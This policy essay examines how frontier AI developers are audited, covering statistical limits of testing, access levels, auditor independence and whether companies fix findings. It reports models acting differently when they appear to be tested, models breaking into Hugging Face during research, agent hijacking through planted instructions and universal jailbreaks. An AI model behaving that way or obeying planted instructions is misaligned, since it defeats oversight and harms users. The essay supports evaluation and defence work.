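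The gap is wider for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of the Brookings Institution and Carnegie Mellon University, says that many existing test practices are poorly suited to agents. A set of single questions can't show what an agent will do when it works for a week with a network connection and runs into an obstacle.

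Low scores also depend on how hard the tester tried. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test safeguards under strong attack, and to test versions of the model without safeguards to see the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. A developer that tests only the protected product learns little about what a user could do after getting past the safeguards.

Test questions also leak into training data, and a model trained on them may reproduce the right answers without having the ability or caution that the test should measure. Manheim notes that developers tune their models to known tests even without copying any questions. A developer could train its filter until it blocks all 1,000 requests in a public set but still misses one in five new ones. An auditor can look for this by writing new requests of the same kind. If the chatbot fails on none of the 300 public requests but on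 12 of 300 new ones, the auditor should report the second figure.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. A clean result then shows only how the model behaves under test, and more trials of the same sort won't help because they share the flaw. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce found that models adapted to who appeared to be using them. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people presented as AI lab employees. Older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this finds problems only after they have happened. Both are right, so an auditor has reason to test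 models and sample their ordinary use, and to state in the report that neither rules out the problem.

### Publishing tests or keeping them secret

Outsiders can repeat a published test, compare developers and judge whether the tasks fit the risk, but developers can also train on it. A secret test stays useful for longer, but readers must trust the auditor's choice of tasks, and a developer that fails can't easily show that the test was flawed. Secrecy has a further use in biology, where the questions and model answers may help an attacker.

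When an auditor sends secret test questions to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer can see them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the problem as mutual, since the developer wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to protect its test. Technical solutions exist in an early form. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried one with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that uses secure hardware to keep each side's material from the other. They tried it only on small systems that weren't in public use.

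Until such tools work on full-size models, auditors depend on companies' promises. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They also suggest planting marked data in the test so that an auditor can detect whether a model was trained on it. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold the secret test sets.

A sensible approach is to publish the method, the number of trials, the scoring rule, the threshold and a few sample tasks, and keep the remaining tasks secret until the auditor retires the set. Readers could then calculate the 3/n bound themselves and check the quality of the tasks after they are retired.

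### Testing from outside and looking inside

An auditor with only outside access sends prompts to a model and reads the answers. This testing can prove that a danger exists, since one reproducible set of weapon instructions is enough. It provides much weaker evidence that a danger is absent or that the company is managing it.

Most outside evaluators have worked this way. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

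Records would show an auditor things that prompting the model can't. If a developer's chatbot fails on 1% of requests and the developer runs the 300-request test 20 times, the developer has about a 63% chance of getting at least one run with no failures to show the auditor. The test logs would reveal the other runs. Staff might explain in interviews why nobody reported them, and access to the model's internals might show whether the version in the logs is the one on sale.

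Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole:

- The auditor examines the main product, while a research model inside the company has wider permissions and weaker controls.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the product no longer matches the one the auditor tested.
- Each component is safe alone, but a user can split a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts across several chats.
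- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without safeguards.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models belongs with the first of these, because it happened during research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught it. Apollo, an evaluation organisation, wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It would be one of those evaluators, but its example holds whoever does the evaluating. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, notes that nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could have discovered or verified the incidents those companies disclosed.

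Chiodo told Krywko that access to people matters most, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and trust in one scale, so that readers can tell how much to rely on a favourable report.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What a report may claim |
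|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Prompts to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements about itself | The auditor found no evidence of a given danger in one system, in the time and with the methods stated |
| 2, moderate | Months at least. Partial access to internals, samples of logs, decision records and interviews across departments | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
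| 3, high | Several years. All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| 4, very high | Continuous. Hardware checks and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the people who designed the checks | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat |

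With more access, the auditor learns more about which model the result applies to, but the 3/n bound stays the same. After 300 clean trials, the auditor can claim only "below 1%", whatever the level. At level 1, the result applies to the version that the company supplied. At level 2, the auditor checks that the public gets the same version. At level 3, continuous monitoring would reveal when an update had made the result obsolete. Only at level 4 could the auditor rule out a hidden copy without safeguards.

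Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. The Illinois law begins to apply at $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost a developer of that size 0.2% of a year's revenue. Expense is therefore a poor excuse for stopping at level 1, which they concede some other industries wouldn't count as an audit.

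In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. Companies have since begun to offer more access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and other developers made similar pledges. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models subvert efforts to align or control them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The six will look at training, testing and internal use, under agreed limits on access.

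Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement does not give them the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Apollo's part looks closer to level 2 than to level 1 in length and reach, but its subject is much narrower than that of a level 2 audit, which would also cover the company's wider safety practices.

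### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues the point in its title and asks how to ensure that the results of the new access are useful. An auditor could spend four months inside a company, read whatever the company provided and report seeing nothing alarming, and a reader would learn only that the company had cooperated.

To produce evidence, the auditor needs a claim that the access could disprove. Suppose a developer states that it monitors every use of its models by its own staff, which a single unmonitored use would disprove. The auditor gets a list of 5,000 uses by staff, picks 60 at random and looks for each in the monitoring records. If all 60 are there, the 3/n bound applies to records as it does to prompts, and the auditor can report with 95% confidence that monitoring missed fewer than 5% of the uses on the list. To find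 uses missing from the list, the auditor would compare it with records of the company's computing power.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design of this kind, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the results. Developers can still make few claims, so evaluators would also need the right to test claims the developer hasn't made, such as that no internal model can reach the open internet.

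Readers also need to know what the auditor could not see. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and the nature of their access. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not merely unfavourable findings. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. That goes too far, because a working recipe for a weapon should be redacted, but a company could describe a great deal as proprietary. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI withholds the logs of a training run, Apollo should be able to tell readers that its conclusions don't cover that run.

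## Auditor competence and independence

Logs and interviews are of little use to an auditor who can't interpret them or is reluctant to publish what they show. A developer could give two firms the same access and get a much more searching report from one than the other, depending on their staff's expertise and what each firm stands to lose by publishing its findings.

### The skills an audit needs

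Auditing a frontier developer takes at least five kinds of skill. Suppose a developer claims that nobody can use its chatbot to make a biological weapon. A model tester has to attack the chatbot and work out how much the results prove. A biologist has to judge whether an answer would help somebody in a laboratory. A security specialist has to find out whether a thief could copy the model and run it without its safeguards. An organisational auditor has to check whether staff follow the company's procedures when a release is running late, and a lawyer has to decide whether a departure from them breaks the law.

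No type of organisation is usually strong in all five, although individual firms vary.

| Type of organisation | Usually strong in | Usually has to bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Organisational audit, rules of evidence, reporting | Model testing, biology |
| Certification bodies | Organisational audit against a management standard, often security | Model testing, biology |
| Specialist evaluators | Model testing, sometimes one field such as biology | Organisational audit, law |
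| Academics | Biology, law, the design of tests | Staff for long audits, secure facilities |
| Government institutes | Model testing, security, classified knowledge of weapons | Organisational audit |

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees named technology, law and policy, and risk management as the three core areas of knowledge. They generally thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists. Groves and colleagues add that the specialists must be able to explain their work to one another. Otherwise, an engineer may build a precise test of the wrong legal concept, and a lawyer on the team may not understand the test well enough to notice.

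Experience auditing one kind of AI doesn't always apply to another. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating autonomous agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Little of what a firm learns from auditing 50 hiring tools would help it establish whether an agent can break out of a test environment.

An AI auditor can hire outside experts for skills its own team lacks, just as an accountant who audits a mining company can hire a geologist to check its reserves. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the team lacks. That requirement is too strict, but an accounting firm that hires a biologist to grade 300 answers must still know enough to ask whether the 300 requests were realistic.

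How far an audit firm can rely on outside experts also depends on the type of assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check whether a developer's own tests support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. A good organisational auditor with expert advisers could manage a confirmatory assessment, but a firm needs its own model testers to apply independent methods.

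### The chain that vouches for an auditor

Most readers of an audit can't judge these skills, so they rely on others to do it. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that an auditing organisation is competent for a stated task. The organisation then chooses and supervises its auditors, who may hold personal certificates.

The word "certified" is confusing because people also use it for products and management systems. Groves and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of British respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they go on sale.

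ISO/IEC 42006 sets AI-specific requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. These add to the general requirements that ISO and the IEC already had for any body that certifies management systems, including requirements on impartiality and auditor competence. Experience in certifying factories' quality systems is therefore not enough to qualify a body to certify AI management systems. A hospital that receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a supplier should ask whether an accredited body issued it.

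Accreditation is evidence of an organisation's competence only in the task it covers, which here is auditing a management system. An accredited body may be very good at confirming that a developer tests its models before release, yet employ nobody who could design such a test or judge its quality.

Accrediting an organisation to test frontier models would be harder. When UKAS accredits a medical laboratory, an assessor can send it a blood sample with a known glucose level and check the result, but nobody knows the correct result for a new frontier model. The nearest equivalent would be to train a model to hide a dangerous ability and see which evaluators find it. An accreditation body could start with such exercises, though an evaluator that finds a planted ability might still miss one that nobody foresaw.

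Several organisations, including BABL AI and ForHumanity, train and certify individual AI auditors. One interviewee in *Going pro?* said that some certificates imply real capability and others just look nice, but "it's hard to know which." Experienced practitioners have little reason to take a course, so a certificate could come to mark its holder as a beginner. Most interviewees wanted some form of accreditation or certification but disagreed about who should run it, and many nominated their own organisations.

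Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms. That seems right, since a general certificate could give a bias auditor false confidence about biology. Separate tracks would also let a certifying body update its requirements for testing AI agents every year without changing those for auditing hiring tools.

### How many auditors there are

The UK government valued the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, growth of about 30% a year, if barriers to the use of AI came down. Groves and colleagues cite figures according to which only about 80 of the more than 500 companies in the market specialise in AI assurance. The government noted that third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market.

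Few organisations can test a frontier model. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has 12 members. The EU's AI Office selected 20 organisations to give it expert advice on evaluators' qualifications. Neither figure is a full count, but both suggest that the field has dozens of organisations rather than hundreds.

Demand for specialist auditors could quickly exceed the supply. If each of the six companies in the White House accord wanted a six-person audit team, the size of Apollo Research's group at OpenAI, for each of four risks, they would need 144 specialists at once. The companies would also be trying to hire the same people for their own staff.

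### What Illinois, the EU and Britain require

Illinois's SB 315 requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify without having model testers on its permanent staff. The section on audits leaves the developer to judge the auditor's competence when hiring, but outsiders can check the audit report's list of staff to see whether any experts took part.

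Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares in the developer but might not cover a $20 million consulting contract, even though the contract would give the auditor a much stronger reason to please the developer than a few shares would. The Act also doesn't clearly bar staff with conflicts of interest from working on the audit, as long as the report discloses the conflicts.

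The EU's AI Office plans to score evaluators of general-purpose models. The European Commission explained in October 2026 that evaluators should know the field of risk, have the skills to evaluate models, and be free from managerial, financial or operational influence by the developer. The AI Office chose the organisations it consulted partly for their experience of evaluating such models, so some of the evaluators it will score probably helped to shape the scoring.

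Unlike the Illinois rules, a score can show that one qualified evaluator is better than another, but the AI Office will have to decide how to combine its parts. If one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 3 for independence, and another scores 6 for both, adding the scores would produce a tie, even though the first evaluator may be too close to the developer to criticise it. Setting a minimum for each part would prevent this.

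Britain has no requirement comparable to either. Its September 2025 roadmap, published under the Starmer government, which left office in 2026, concentrates on building a market. The planned code of ethics and skills framework point towards certifying individual professionals. Starting with individuals is practical because experts can agree on a list of skills before there is an agreed standard for testing models, whereas an accreditation body needs a standard to assess firms against. However, Groves and colleagues found that practitioners still disagree about which skills matter and how to apply them, which reduces this advantage. Certifying an individual also does not establish whether the person's employer depends on the company under audit.

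### Fees and future access

Under both SB 315 and the White House accord, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. A specialist evaluator that earns equal fees from five developers would lose a fifth of its income if a harsh report drove one away. This puts pressure on the evaluator to soften its findings, even if the client makes no threat. Banning fees that depend on the audit's results doesn't remove that pressure, because the evaluator could still lose next year's contract.

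*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies fund their evaluations without choosing the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes a federal body that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to audits. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar arrangement.

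Having a clearinghouse assign auditors would remove most of their incentive to please a particular client. The clearinghouse would have to match auditors' skills to the job, because a random draw could send a biology laboratory to audit server security. A larger weakness is that the fee system would be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help set up, and notes that philanthropic funding has been unpredictable and too small. A pooled fund would prevent a single developer from cutting off an evaluator's funding in retaliation. But the forum is the developers' association, so evaluators as a group would still depend on the industry unless someone else decided who received the money.

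Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to grant access to unreleased models, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict access once the evaluator finds something worrying. To protect the next review as well, the agreement would have to last several years, or an outside body would have to appoint the evaluators.

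### Funders and former colleagues

Many specialist evaluators rely on donations instead of fees. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the connections among members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Guidelight's chief executive, for instance, previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity linked to the movement.

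Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR, a non-profit evaluator, which asks its staff whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same network of links with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies. Most people would probably have less trust in an assessment made under those conditions.

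The map shows connections, but it doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman's complaint is about structure and public trust, not individual misconduct. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor with shares in an AI company may prefer reassuring results, while a charity that exists to prevent catastrophes may prefer alarming ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which evaluators can manage by disclosing them and keeping conflicted staff out of the work.

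Advising developers can also create a conflict of interest. METR's *November 2025 progress report* describes its continuing support for AI companies as they develop their safety policies. If METR later judged one of those policies, it could be assessing its own advice. Avani Desai's warning about firms that assess controls they helped design therefore applies to charities as well as commercial consultants.

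### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard for outside evaluations in December 2025, as Transluce's *Governance* page records. It is called AEF-1 and comes with a checklist. SecureBio, an evaluator of biological risks that helped to write AEF-1, has described how it meets the main conditions:

- **Access:** SecureBio tests a version of the model close to the one the public will get and asks for another without safety filters. If its access was insufficient, its report makes that clear.
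- **Conflicts of interest:** It discloses its funding and other conflicts, and refuses money that depends on results. No developer may control its work.
- **Control of the analysis:** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
- **Transparency:** It discloses which tests it ran, with which settings, and what it found.
- **Sensitive information:** It withholds dangerous or proprietary details, but developers can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

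The AI Evaluator Forum proposed further conditions in its September 2026 open letter on evaluators who work inside companies. It said that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, which is stricter than any condition in SB 315. The Forum also called for several evaluators with different viewpoints at each company, direct communication with the company's board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

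After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the forum pointed to AEF-1 in response. Bak-Coleman replied with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which lists what it calls loopholes in AEF-1. The most serious concerns employment. The checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but it has no specific question about people who left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting job there or are discussing a job offer. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

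Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist did not capture this because it asked about simultaneous employment, for which "No" was an accurate answer. METR appears to have told readers about the talks anyway, since Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from disclosures published with the assessment. California's law on registered auditors will forbid such talks during an audit.

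AEF-1 also leaves a gap by prohibiting the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator without expressly prohibiting control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the public announcements give no sign of it. The forum's letter partly closes the gap by ruling out evaluators that any frontier company owns or governs, but it doesn't specify whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

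Some of the other loopholes are narrower than Bak-Coleman suggests, because AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Any sensible reading of that duty would cover a pending job offer or a sister with shares in the developer. But the evaluator decides what is relevant, and people judge their own conflicts leniently. It would be easy to add a specific question with a time limit, which evaluators would find hard to evade.

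Like developers' safety frameworks, AEF-1 also has the weakness of being written by the organisations it governs. Those organisations fill in the checklist themselves, and outsiders can't easily check their answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to 12 evaluation projects, but the contracts were private, so it had to judge independence from visible signs. Publishing the main terms of each contract, including who can end it and when, would make such checks more useful.

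### The case for accredited firms

Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues that assurance firms have already solved much of this problem. Over decades, they have developed rules on competence, independence and quality review for work on accounts, cybersecurity and privacy. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business relationships before they start, use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and, where appropriate, be accredited. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so these rules would favour it over a small research group without a compliance department.

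The proposals are still sensible. Independent quality review, in particular, would give AEF-1 the outside check it lacks. Desai also concedes that both technical evaluators and assurance professionals are needed, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. In one recent product, the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and a company called AIUC combine a standard examination of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

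Europe's platform audits are a reason for caution, however. The big accounting firms had all the professional rules that Desai recommends, yet in the first round it was a consultancy, FTI, that found a company had failed its risk duties. The case shows that professional rules alone don't make an auditor willing to judge hard questions, though one case can't show that consultants are more willing to do so than accountants.

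The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Accreditation could increase that risk by giving a narrow report more authority than its scope justifies.

### Hiring from the companies under audit

Some of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. Someone who ran release tests at a developer knows which logs exist and which checks staff skip when short of time. An auditor without that background may never ask for the right file. But a former employee may also have conflicts of interest, such as friends on the safety team, unsold shares or hopes of returning.

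A blanket ban on former employees of AI developers would exclude many experienced auditors. Suppose an evaluator has 12 model testers, six of whom left frontier developers within the past four years, two from each of three companies. Barring all six from auditing any developer would leave six testers for every audit. Barring them only from auditing their former employers would leave ten for each of those three companies and all 12 for the rest. The narrower rule keeps most of the expertise, but the testers would have to sell their shares in developers, since someone with a stake in one developer could profit from a harsh report on its rival.

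Rules about auditors' past jobs don't prevent attachments that form during the audit. Chiodo worries about auditors who get a desk and a badge and go to staff drinks on Fridays, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating auditors would limit this, but each replacement would need time to learn how the company works. A four-month placement such as Apollo's gives evaluators less time both to make friends and to learn where things go wrong.

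Medicine has a better compromise than either a ban or simple disclosure. Under the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology's process for writing treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations, as Bak-Coleman notes. Similarly, former employees of a developer could advise an audit team on where to look and what an odd result might mean, while people without recent ties decide what to conclude. Illinois already requires a lead auditor to sign each report, so the state could start by requiring that person not to have worked for, held shares in or discussed a job with a frontier developer in the previous four years.

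## Whether AI developers act on audit findings

Even a skilled, independent auditor makes a model safer only if the developer changes something. Suppose an evaluator reports in March that a chatbot's filter misses dangerous requests in Portuguese, and the developer releases a better filter in May. The report led to the improvement only if the developer wouldn't have made the change without it. The developer's engineers may have found the same gap in February, or the new filter may have been part of a planned upgrade.

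Showing that an audit finding led a developer to act requires a dated finding, a later change that addresses it, a reason to link the two, and some idea of what the developer would have done without the audit. Most of the available evidence lacks the last of these.

### How often companies document a response

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026 and written by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, counts companies' responses to evaluation findings. It starts from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrows down the findings by fixed rules.

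| What they counted | Number | Rule for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about frontier models | 1,120 | Each distinct finding in the 449 reports |
| Adverse findings | 211 | An empirical result about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard, as developers' own safety frameworks describe such hazards |
| Significant risks | 179 | Met risk criteria that the researchers had set beforehand |
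| Significant risks without a documented response | 154 (86%) | The company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate mitigation and explicitly attributed it |

Companies had documented a mitigation for the other 25 findings, or 14%. A mitigation could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The researchers found some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

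These rules count only documented responses, so they miss changes that a company makes without crediting the audit. If the developer in the example released its Portuguese filter without mentioning the evaluator, the finding would count among the 154 with no documented response. If companies had fixed half of those 154 problems without saying so, the true response rate would be 57% (102 of 179) instead of 14%. The measured rate can also be too high, because a company may credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned.

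The rules also affect which findings are counted. A finding must concern an identifiable model or developer, so anonymised results are excluded. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that the UK institute anonymised its published test results for four leading models. A fault that an evaluator reports privately may never appear in a published report. The researchers used developers' frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard, so a finding about bad medical advice would probably not qualify, even if the advice affected many patients.

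Most of the 449 reports came from voluntary evaluations rather than audits against a benchmark, so the 86% figure is not a failure rate for audits. A university team that publishes an attack on a chatbot usually has no agreed criterion for failure, and the developer has no duty to respond. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards, a more modest purpose than getting developers to fix problems.

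This is still a poor result for anyone who hoped that publishing a hazard would be enough. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. The count partly supports this, since in 154 cases outsiders showed a significant risk and got no specific public answer. But it is a better argument for requiring companies to answer than for giving up evaluations.

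### What the public record leaves out

Counts of public documents depend on what companies choose to publish as well as on what they do. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of the models, nine of which had a result by launch. Customers couldn't have relied on private tests, but the companies may have run them on many of the other models, so the count doesn't show that 96% went untested.

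American developers publish more, though unevenly. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and found that 68% were internal. Brundage and colleagues found that the cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and include little about their methods. When a card omits an evaluator's findings, readers can't tell whether the developer acted on them.

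Some of the gaps in the record are due to contracts. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5 could publish tests of the released model freely, but needed approval to publish work done under confidentiality before release. The record is therefore likely to be least complete for pre-release work, when a finding could most easily change a product.

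Some recent agreements give developers less control over publication. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report without requiring approval of the text, but the published version omits some supporting context without marking each omission. Other agreements have an exit clause that lets a developer stop publication altogether. If developers use it, a study of published findings would miss the cases in which they most disliked the result.

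### Two findings that led to repairs

In July 2025, OpenAI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began looking for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI staff had early access, which helped them learn how the system's parts fit together, and they later attacked the released version.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new software vulnerabilities that it first thought attackers could not use because of OpenAI's other protections. Its staff then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the attack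 immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI made the repair within a day of CAISI's report, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI might eventually have found the flaws itself, but the attack required expertise in both ordinary software security and AI, and even CAISI's specialists had nearly dismissed it. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't describe what it changed or report that CAISI tried the attack again. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI with security improvements but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details.

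From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether OpenAI's safeguards could stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse. The institute attacked the system, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week.

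OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Several concerned "universal jailbreaks", attacks that get round safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI used a set of these jailbreaks to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. Other reports showed that dangerous material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the configuration to prevent this.

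By the end, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. UK AISI's assessment is stronger evidence than a company's statement that it has fixed a problem. However, OpenAI was still developing some of these safeguards and would have improved them somewhat anyway. The testers also had information that real attackers lack and worked with account bans switched off, so some of the faults would have been hard to exploit in practice.

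Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes similar work, reporting that both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting jailbreaks, before it deployed models such as Claude Opus 4. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* adds that one universal jailbreak was so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it. A repair that requires substantial work is better evidence of how a company will treat unwelcome findings than one that requires little.

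These accounts show that outside testing can change a product, but not how often it does. Companies have more reason to publicise the faults they fixed than the ones they didn't.

The effect of having outsiders review a developer's own risk assessment is harder to trace. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists such reviews alongside 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. METR takes no payment for this work. The list doesn't record what any developer changed as a result, and would be much more useful if it did.

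### Naming companies in public

The clearest before-and-after result is older and concerns simpler software. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed people's gender from photographs. Their study, Gender Shades, used pictures of members of parliament, with a better balance of skin types and genders than the usual test sets. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

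Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017, without company names in the text, and published the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the three named companies and on Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered.

| Company | Named in the first study | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
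|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The named companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men, which were already close to zero, barely changed. General progress in the technology could have produced some of this pattern, but IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when announcing their new versions.

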